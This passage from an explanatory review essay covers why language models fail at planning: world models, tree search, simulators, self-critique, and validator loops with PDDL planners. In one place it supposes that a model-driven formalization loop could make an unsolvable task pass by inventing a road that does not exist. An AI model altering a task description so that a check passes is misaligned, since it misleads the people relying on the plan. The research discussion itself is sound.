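The claim that language models have no world model is therefore hard to defend, at least if a partial map counts. It is much more plausible that they lack a reliable model of everyday life, though these experiments don't prove it. Beckmann and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with several smaller ones about what a network represents, whether it can keep track of its position, and whether it uses both when it acts. The Manhattan network would do well on the first question but sometimes lose track of its position, so a better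 map might not prevent its worst mistakes.

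## Would a better world model fix the planning failures?

Someone who knows how every chess piece moves may still play badly, because choosing a good move also requires looking far enough ahead. Similarly, even if language models lack a reliable model of everyday life, their plans could fail for a different reason. Researchers can test this by supplying the missing world model. If its absence is why the plans fail, they should get much better.

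Since 2023, researchers have given language models predicted states, lists of legal moves and exact simulators. Plans improved greatly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Even a large improvement doesn't show that a poor world model caused the failures, because extra information can also help a model that already contained it but wasn't using it.

### Asking the model what would happen next

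Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* that language models struggle with plans that people find easy because the models "lack an internal world model to predict the world state". People imagine where several actions would lead before choosing one, whereas a language model writes one step after another.

Their remedy, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), uses one language model in two roles. As the agent, it rates or proposes actions. As the world model, it receives a state and an action and describes what would change. An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search decides which possibilities to explore. It builds a tree of states connected by actions, repeating four stages:

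1. Starting from the initial state, it follows promising actions until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It adds several possible actions there, and the language model predicts the state that each would produce.
3. It continues from one of these states, taking the action with the best immediate reward each time, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. It uses the rewards along that path to update its estimate of each action on it.

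In the first stage, the algorithm has to balance actions that have gone well against actions it has hardly tried. It picks the action a with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )
```

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of taking action a in state s. N(s) is how often the search has visited s, N(s, a) is how often it has tried a there, and w sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose the search has visited the start of the three-block task nine times, picking up B eight times and unstacking C once. If the estimated rewards are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and w is 1, the scores are about 1.1 and 1.9. The search therefore tries unstacking C next, although picking up B has the higher estimated reward.

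Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld with LLaMA-33B, a Meta model from 2023.

| Method | 2-step tasks | 4-step tasks | 6-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

RAP solved 64% of all the tasks, compared with about 48% for GPT-4, a much stronger model. On a larger set of Blocksworld tasks, RAP raised the score of another model, Llama 2 70B, from 5% to 51%. With RAP, the model still solved only 9% of the 12-step tasks.

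These are large gains, and the second row of the table shows that they didn't come just from more attempts. But RAP added more than a world model. A program used the rules of Blocksworld to list the legal actions, so the language model couldn't choose an illegal one. The reward counted how many of the goal's conditions each predicted state met. The search could also abandon a bad start, which a model writing a single plan couldn't do. The main results don't separate the effect of the predicted states from the effects of these other aids.

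The reasoning behind the claim also has a problem. RAP gets its world model by prompting the same language model to predict what would happen. If the predictions are good enough to plan with, the language model already had much of the knowledge it supposedly lacked. It lacked a procedure for generating those predictions and comparing them.

RAP helped less with school mathematics problems. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% with a single attempt and 46.8% with a majority vote over ten attempts. RAP with ten rounds reached 48.6%, or 51.6% when it also combined the answers from different rounds. Majority voting therefore seems to provide most of the improvement without a world model or a search tree.

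### What if the simulator is exact?

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested what happens when the predictions are perfect. They gave nine models that can read images a copy of the environment, where the models could try an action and see its result before taking it for real. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

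GPT-5's average success rate rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini's from 41% to 43%. One model's average stayed the same, and the averages of the other six fell by between 4 and 8 percentage points. Success rates should have risen sharply if poor foresight had been the main problem.

Many models hardly used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in only 21% of tasks. But Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate its actions first, the average score fell on all four kinds of task. The agents often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress.

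The simulator did help GPT-5, whose success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The researchers didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current agents may make better use of such a tool. Even so, most of the tested agents did no better with access to an exact world model, which is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the causal claim.

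An ordinary search program makes much better use of a world model than a language model does. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes a Python program that computes the legal moves and their results. Monte Carlo tree search uses this program to choose moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that this combination won by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four against the same language model when the language model chose its own moves.

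In that experiment, the language model described the game accurately enough for a program to play well from the description, but the model itself played badly. This is good evidence that a system can represent a game's rules without being able to use them to search for good moves. But the evidence comes from familiar games whose rules fit in a prompt. Nobody can write a similar program for a wedding, so a search would have much less information to use in planning one.

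### Legal moves in the 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3×3 frame. A player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and none needs more than 31 moves, so a search program can solve any of them easily.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random puzzle positions, without letting them run code. GPT-5-Thinking scored highest, solving 30% when its prompt included three examples of a simple search. Gemini solved at most one puzzle under any prompt, and Llama solved none. These two failed mostly by making illegal moves, which suggests they had lost track of the board.

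The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when the prompt also explained its mistake and gave the length of the shortest remaining solution. Gemini rose from 2% to 18% just from restarting at a valid position, without any explanation. This fits the idea that losing track of the state was part of the problem.

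In the final test, the researchers supplied the current position and a list of the legal moves before every move, so the models only had to choose one and no longer had to track the board. None of the four models solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. GPT-5-mini usually kept moving until it reached the limit of 50 moves. On average, it made nearly 47 valid moves but got only about six moves closer to the goal.

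Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are weak at planning even when state tracking isn't the bottleneck. But the test's design may have contributed to the score of zero. The researchers asked for one move at a time and carried over only the previous move from one request to the next. A model that had worked out a 20-move solution couldn't keep it and had to start again after the first move. It also had no record of the positions it had visited, even though returning to one of them ended the run.

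A model that could reliably find a shortest solution from any position would still have succeeded, because the first move of each solution would have brought it one step closer to the goal. So the result shows that these models weren't reliable solvers, but it is weak evidence about how well they search when they can keep notes. GPT-5-Thinking's 30% and 68% are better evidence of that.

### A corridor with nothing to decide

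*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes almost all the searching from Sokoban. Each map is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to walk up to the box and keep pushing. The 80 maps use corridors between 5 and 100 squares long, each in four orientations.

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-oss-120B did well on short corridors, but their accuracy fell quickly when a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and they failed almost completely on the longest corridors. On long corridors they often reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, usually because they were stuck repeating the same step, so a higher limit might not have helped much.

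Monti and colleagues think the models mainly miscounted. The prompt shows the corridor as rows of identical characters, and a model that misjudges the corridor's length will push the box the wrong number of times. A general limit on how far ahead language models can plan can't explain the failures, at least for the strongest models, because GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps in a test by Corrêa and colleagues.

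The experiment with planning tools supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini, the only model the researchers found able to use the tools properly, had to describe each map in PDDL. The researchers supplied the rules of the game, and a classical planner found the solution. Accuracy became steadier and fell more slowly as the corridors got longer, but the improvement was modest. Only 7 of the 320 runs failed because of syntax errors. Much more often, GPT-5-mini gave the corridor the wrong length in its description, and the planner correctly solved the map it was given.

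Exact rules and a complete search couldn't correct a plan that started from a wrong description. A better record of the state would have helped, so this experiment gives some support to the world-model diagnosis. But the models made the error when reading the map, before they had to predict what an action would do. They also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although the puzzle is the same, so part of the difficulty probably came from how the maps were written as text.

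### Single steps and distant possibilities

Predicting the effect of one action and judging where many actions could lead may be separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for evidence of this using 1,040 questions about formal planning tasks, 130 of each of eight kinds. Some are about a single step, such as which actions are possible now. Others are about whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts every valid plan must make true along the way. In the three-block task, a single-step question could be "What changes when the hand lifts C?", and a question about all valid plans could be "Does A have to be clear at some point?"

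The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. The model with the best balance between accuracy and simplicity had two abilities:

```
P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)
```

Each θ is the language model's level of one ability, and each b is how much of that ability the question demands. The function σ turns the difference between θ and b into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 19%.

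Larger model size and written reasoning greatly improved the first ability, which mainly concerns single steps, but barely changed the second, which mainly concerns what is reachable. An increase in size that added 4.34 points to the first added only 0.07 to the second. Written reasoning slightly lowered the second, and so did giving the models files for recording the states they had checked and the dead ends they had found.

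This matters for the causal claim because predicting the next state from an action is the core of a world model in LeCun's sense. The models in this study were getting better at such predictions but not much better at judging where a long series of actions could lead.

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B the missing information, a complete list of the states or facts that could be reached. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because it described the task wrongly or the program went wrong while listing the states. The model did worse with a partial list than with no list.

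The complete list helped much less with the other two kinds of question that depend on what is reachable. Accuracy on which actions could ever become possible rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and accuracy on facts that every plan must make true fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.3%.

Another experiment suggests that models don't fully use the information they represent internally. Probes trained on the models' internal activity correctly predicted whether a proposed answer was valid 66% of the time, while the models themselves were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was widest for questions about the effects of a single action, where the probe was right 88% of the time.

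The probes learned from examples labelled as valid or invalid, and some of their advantage may have come from this training, so their results don't prove that the models "knew" the answers. On two of the three kinds of question about reachability, the probes were right only about 58% of the time, which suggests that the models' internal activity held less information about those answers. A model that made full use of that activity would probably still make many mistakes on those questions.

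The second ability stayed flat in the study, but the largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might be different. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on tasks with hundreds of blocks suggest that it has more of this ability or can manage without it, since a planner can find one valid route to the goal without knowing everything that is reachable.

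### Does the architecture rule out planning?

Newport argued in 2024 that the architecture of language models makes planning impossible. If that were true, supplying a world model would not help. In one of his examples, GPT-4 had to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106. The solution is to change the 4 to a 6, which a person can find by imagining the effect of each change. GPT-4 got it wrong. Newport attributed such failures to an inability to simulate the future.

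*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models can plan ahead without writing anything down. In its puzzle, equally long paths start from the same point. The model receives a jumbled list of connections and the end point of one path, and must name that path's first stop. All the first stops look alike, so the model has to trace the whole path internally.

| Model | Greatest depth with better-than-chance answers |
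|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o, after training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 steps |

The gains are tiny compared with the increase in size, so Newport was largely right about how little planning a model does in a single pass. The figures slightly overstate the models' ability, because they count any depth at which a model did detectably better than guessing.

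But architecture doesn't fully explain the limit. Models trained only on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass by training on a mixture of shallow and deep puzzles. A network with a fixed number of layers must have some limit, but current models seem to fall short of that limit because of how they learn.

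The task became easy when Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each step. After only 20 training updates, the models solved puzzles 20 steps deep, the most the researchers tried. The iteration that Newport thought impossible can happen in the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro also matched a classical planner without tools in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, so the claim that language models can never plan no longer holds. Newport could reply that planning in writing isn't "true planning", but then it's unclear what practical limit his argument predicts.

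Newport also recommended combining language models with other systems that can simulate the future. The Connect Four result supports that advice, though it doesn't show that the combination is always necessary.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) think that models also plan more consistently once they are continuing their own text. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, they had two small models write long lists of guesses at people's heights. At first, the models' internal activity predicted little beyond the next few numbers, but predictions eight tokens ahead became much more accurate as the lists grew. However, the researchers always took each model's most probable next token, which can lead to repetitive lists, and repetition would also make later numbers easier to predict.

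### Which causes matter most?

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing the causes directly. They gave models three kinds of perfect help in three simple games: an accurate description of the current state, a hint about the best next step, and a shorter history without distracting details.

Hints about the next step were the most consistently useful, which is unsurprising because with them the model doesn't have to search. The description of the state helped most in a game about exploring a tree, where the player has to remember which branches are still unexplored, but made little difference in a game about crossing a grid. Shorter histories helped models with 4 or 8 billion parameters but sometimes hurt those with 14 or 32 billion. The models ran without extended reasoning, so these results are most relevant to small models that answer quickly.

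The other experiments also differ in how much work they left to the language model.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the language model still had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, Blocksworld | Legal actions and a tree search | Rate actions and predict states | Success on 4-step tasks rises from 2% to 88% |
| *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Connect Four | A tree search | Write the rules as a program | Beats the same model playing alone 29–1 |
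| Qian and colleagues, four tasks | An exact simulator | Search, and interpret the results | GPT-5 gains 1 point; most models do worse |
| Schepanowski and Ling, 8-puzzle | The current board and legal moves | Search, without keeping a plan | No puzzles solved |
| Monti and colleagues, corridors | The rules and a classical planner | Describe the map | Modest improvement |

The two large gains came when a separate program did the searching and the language model could describe the states or rules well enough. Supplying accurate states without a search helped little. Weak search therefore explains many failures on formal tasks better than a missing world model does.

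For a model that answers directly, though, too little room to reason probably matters even more. In the path puzzle, writing out the steps increased the length of path that models could manage from a handful of moves to 20. The reasoning model QwQ also did far better on ordinary Blocksworld tasks than a conventional model of the same size and family. More reasoning gives a model a chance to search and to record the state, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do either well, as the loops in the corridor puzzles show.

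Poor state tracking comes third among the causes of planning failures. It clearly causes illegal moves and miscounted corridors, but correcting it often exposes another weakness. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) found that state tracking still matters for newer models. In tasks about mixing liquids, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the researchers removed the instructions either to track the state or to break the goal into subgoals.

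Failure to use what the network represents ranks last among the explanations for planning failures on formal tasks, mainly because there is little direct evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from probes in fairly small models.

The order is probably different for everyday plans. In the simulated kitchen, Lu and colleagues reduced GPT-5.4's latent failures by reminding it to look for hazards, but not by telling it to track the state. A more accurate simulator would have helped only if the model had also used it to check whether the board was clean.

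A better world model would help most where a language model can't predict what an action will do, which is more likely in a workshop or on a building site than in Blocksworld. None of these experiments tested the kind of world model that LeCun wants to train on video and sensor data, so they can't show how much it would improve plans for physical work.

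## How can a plan be checked before anyone relies on it?

People who use plans written by language models need to catch the mistakes before acting on them. They can ask the model to review its own plan, or they can use an outside check, such as a validator, a planner, a trial run or an expert review.

| Way of checking | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own plan | Any kind of mistake, in any field | Mistakes it also makes as a reviewer | Several more calls to the model |
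| A validator executes the plan | Every broken rule in its domain description | Anything the description leaves out | Someone has to write the description |
| A planner works from a description the model wrote | Steps in an impossible order | Errors in the description | More calls to the model, and the planner's search |
| A trial run | Problems that appear during the trial | Delayed or rare harm | Time and materials |
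| An expert reads the plan | Broken rules that nobody has written down | Whatever the expert overlooks | An expert's time for every plan |

### When the model marks its own work

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld tasks and then judge them. If GPT-4 rejected a plan, it explained why and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 40 tasks with a single attempt and 55 with self-checking. When the validator VAL did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved 88.

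GPT-4's main fault when checking plans was approving invalid ones. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those. But the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so this sample overrepresents the invalid plans it would approve. A follow-up paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), tested GPT-4 on a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 approved 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or about 19%.

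Even a 19% error rate causes serious trouble when the model keeps trying. Suppose GPT-4 can't solve a task, so every plan it writes is bad, and it approves each bad plan with probability f. If its judgements are independent, the chance that it approves at least one bad plan within k rounds is:

```
P(bad plan approved) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ
```

With f at 0.186, this chance is 19% after one round, 64% after five and 95% after fifteen. Retrying therefore makes an unreliable judge more likely to accept a bad plan. With a sound validator, f is zero, so it never accepts a bad plan, however many attempts are made.

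Stechly and colleagues tried two other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports the first error | Sound checker, 15 attempts without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
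| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on every task except ordinary Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers and often replaced them with wrong ones. Its criticisms included connections that weren't in the graph.

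More recent results are better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. The model wrote up to 11 plans per task and accepted or rejected each one by majority vote across five separate reviews. With perfect feedback from VAL, it reached 91.5%.

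Most of the improvement came from the instructions to the reviewer. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state, as a validator does, but in prose. On tasks with three to seven blocks, reviewing plans this way raised the score from about 56% to 80%. Asking the model to reason through the plan without the rules raised it by only about one point. The most common error was still approving an invalid plan. The better results also required about six calls to the model per task, or 14 with the five votes.

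Those models date from 2024, before reasoning models were common. Reasoning models already do some checking before they answer, so another round may add little. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent reasoning model, on 106 planning tasks. It solved 79 by planning directly and 74 with ISR-LLM, which has the model check and revise its own plan. The comparison is imperfect because ISR-LLM used examples from a different domain and its plans often broke the required format. In the simulated kitchen, a checklist of likely errors helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a lot. Self-review seems to work best when someone tells the model which rules to check.

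Kambhampati suggested in 2024 that training data may explain some of the successes other researchers had reported with self-review. For common tasks such as school word problems, the web contains typical mistakes and their corrections as well as right answers. If this explanation is correct, self-review should be least reliable on unusual tasks, where people also have the least to compare a plan with.

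### Propose, check and retry

Kambhampati's group recommends leaving the judging to other programs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. A translator, which may also be a language model, converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
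3. "Hard" critics such as VAL check correctness, timing or budgets. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. If the plan fails, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which can list every error or just ask for another attempt.
5. The model proposes a new plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic approves or the rounds run out.

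If the model proposed the invalid four-step plan for the three-block task, the controller would send the model VAL's report that A isn't clear. The model could then add the two steps that move C out of the way.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 received this kind of feedback on tasks it had already failed. Within 15 rounds, it produced valid plans for 41 of 50 Blocksworld tasks and 35 of 50 Logistics tasks, but only 5 of 50 disguised Blocksworld tasks. Together with the tasks GPT-4 had solved at the first attempt, the Blocksworld result implies an overall score of about 88%, the same as in the 2023 experiment with VAL.

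The gains were smaller in absolute terms on the TravelPlanner test. Kambhampati and colleagues turned its constraints into automatic critics and report about six times the baseline score after ten rounds. The best earlier methods scored only 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a sixfold gain would still mean solving only about 4% of trips.

The loop is sound as long as its hard critics are, but it isn't complete, because it may run out of rounds without finding a plan. That is usually better than returning a bad one. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the approach in four scheduling domains and state that the guarantee requires a complete set of sound verifiers. If the only verifier checks the budget, for example, the loop can return a trip that reaches a museum on a day it's closed, even if the budget check is perfect.

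Researchers disagree about how much detail a model needs to be given about its errors. Stechly and colleagues argue that most of the gain comes from having many attempts and a sound checker. Their figures support this in three of the four cases, but in Blocksworld, the score rose to 87% when the model was given the first error, compared with 60% when it was told only that the plan was wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), which used validator feedback in training, also found that detailed feedback worked better. Extra rounds of detailed feedback added 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 when the feedback said only whether the plan was valid.

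VAL costs almost nothing to run, but the repeated calls to the model can be expensive. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports stopping a test on ten-city trips after four rounds because it had already cost $535. With the cheaper o1-mini, a whole set of calendar-scheduling tasks cost $2.70, and the model got 94% right.

A plan can also be checked before the model has finished reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (2026) extracts a provisional plan from the unfinished reasoning, runs VAL on it, and can then intervene. This could keep the model from building a long stretch of reasoning on an early mistake, but the method needs the same formal rules as any other use of VAL.

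### Repairing a plan

A planner can also repair a faulty plan directly. LPG, a classical planner, starts from a draft, looks for flaws such as unmet preconditions, and changes the plan until it has none. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* tested LPG on drafts by GPT-4, and every repaired plan was valid.

| Domain | Search steps from an empty plan | Search steps from a random plan | Search steps from GPT-4's plan |
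|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

GPT-4's drafts evidently contained useful material, except when the names were disguised. LPG kept about half of each draft when repairing it. But LPG could solve these tasks without a draft, and on ordinary Blocksworld its plans were longer when it started from GPT-4's drafts (10.8 actions on average) than when it started from nothing (8.5). The drafts saved seven search steps, which hardly justifies calling a language model. Repair makes more sense when the draft contains choices that the user wants to keep, and some versions of LPG are designed to change as little of the draft as possible.

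### Letting a planner do the planning

Another option is to have the language model translate the request into PDDL and a classical planner find the plan. This division suits both programs, because language models are good at turning ordinary language into code and planners track the state correctly.

The translation scales well when the request spells everything out. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of Blocksworld in PDDL and descriptions of tasks in English. Gemini 3 Flash solved at most 20% of 30-block tasks when it planned directly, but it translated tasks correctly up to 100 blocks. The accuracy of an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell to 30% at 100 blocks. Of its incorrect translations, 64% had extra facts about the starting state and 57% had missing goals.

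People often describe large tasks briefly, such as "all the even-numbered blocks are in one stack." To translate that sentence into PDDL, the model has to write out thousands of facts. In a sandwich-serving domain with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% of the translations right and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 90%. With 1,000 children, neither could finish. The researchers' remedy is to have the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. This also used far less reasoning on large tasks.

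Training helps smaller models. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write task files in 13 domains. Among files that followed PDDL's syntax, the share a planner could solve rose from 10% before training to 80% afterwards. A loop that returned the planner's error messages to the model added less than one percentage point. A typical mistake was to list a truck, a package and their locations correctly but omit the road between two of the places, so the truck could never leave.

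The loop stops once the planner can solve the task, even if the description is wrong. If the road really is closed, the correct description has no solution, and the easiest way to make the task solvable is to add a road that doesn't exist. All the tasks in the benchmark have solutions, so the results can't show how often this would happen in practice.

*PDDLCoder* was a harder test because the models also had to work out the rules. Laule and colleagues gave them a plain description of each domain and the names of the actions, but no preconditions or effects. The model could edit its PDDL, run a planner and ask a second copy of itself to criticize the resulting plan. A separate simulation with the correct rules then executed the final plan. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system solved 95 of the 106 tasks, compared with 79 when the model planned directly.

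| Model that wrote the PDDL | Tasks for which the planner found a plan | Plans that failed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 104 | 9 (9%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96 | 31 (32%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 60 | 49 (82%) |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 23 | 22 (96%) |

Nearly all these failed plans were probably valid under the description the model had written. A few may have failed because of errors in converting them to the simulation's format, but that conversion worked for 98% of correct plans.

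In one domain, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, and the models often left out the rule that it can't take a ring from under another one. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved only 12 of these 30 tasks without the critic and 28 with it. The critic worked well partly because it wasn't given the PDDL, so it compared the plan with the original request instead of with the faulty rules. Using the critic also more than doubled the amount of text the model wrote. When the same model planned directly, it solved 29 of the 30 tasks, so it apparently followed a rule in its own plans that it didn't write down for the planner.

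### A valid plan for the wrong kitchen

The chicken salad from the SIMMER study shows how a validator can approve a dangerous plan. Suppose someone describes slicing like this:

```
(:action slice
  :parameters (?food ?board)
  :precondition (and (on ?food ?board) (holding knife))
  :effect (sliced ?food))
```

The robot can slice the vegetables on the unwashed chicken board without violating a precondition, and doing so meets the goal, so VAL reports that the plan is valid. That is correct for the kitchen as described, but the description leaves out bacteria. A planner working from this description is even more likely than a language model to produce the unsafe plan. Washing the board adds a step and achieves nothing that the description mentions, so a planner looking for a short plan will leave it out. A language model might include the washing because that step is common in its training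 text.

A better description lets contamination spread in both directions:

```
  :effect (and (sliced ?food)
               (when (raw-meat ?food) (contaminated ?board))
               (when (contaminated ?board) (contaminated ?food)))
```

Even now, VAL would accept the plan. The vegetables become contaminated, but the goal doesn't rule that out. Someone also has to add the condition that no contaminated food reaches the plate, and then VAL will reject the plan when it checks the goal at the end. The new description still doesn't account for the knife, which also touched the chicken.

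A validator's certificate is therefore only as reliable as the description it uses. Kambhampati and colleagues want language models to draft these descriptions and experts to correct them, once for each domain. That is much less work than checking every plan, but an error in the description will affect every plan that depends on it. Experts can guard against this by running the validator on plans they already know are bad. If it approves the plan for the contaminated salad, they have found a missing rule before anyone relies on the validator.

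### When nobody can write the rules down

Even for a wedding or a house move, a program can check some of the plan's rules, such as those on the budget, opening hours and number of guests. The rest have to be checked another way.

A trial run tests the plan in the real world. A company moving its files to a new server can move one small department first. The trial will reveal a missing password or a broken link, but perhaps not a backup that fails a month later. A trial can also take a long time. In the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues, carrying out each idea took an average of 103 hours. A simulator is easier to run many times, but as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, someone has to write it, and it can leave out relevant facts, such as the presence of bacteria, just as a PDDL file can.

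Staged execution means carrying out the real plan in parts and checking the result of each part before starting the next. It is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo. The company can keep the old server until staff have opened their files on the new one, and a couple can get the venue's written confirmation before they post the invitations. Staging delays the plan and requires keeping two options open for a while. Because latent failures produce no error messages, someone also has to decide in advance what to look for at each stage.

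Expert reviewers can catch a missing legal waiting period or an unsafe dose that no program checks for, but they also make mistakes, as they did when they overrated AI research proposals on paper. Kambhampati and colleagues give NASA's mission planning as an example of how to divide the work. Several people and programs each examine a plan from their own point of view. Approval from one of them means only that it found no problem from that point of view, so an engineer who approves the power supply hasn't approved the landing site.

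An expert needs about as much time to review the hundredth plan as the first. A validator needs a formal description, which takes a lot of work to write but very little to use afterwards. Writing one makes sense for a hospital that schedules operating rooms every day, but for a single wedding, calling the caterer is a better use of time.
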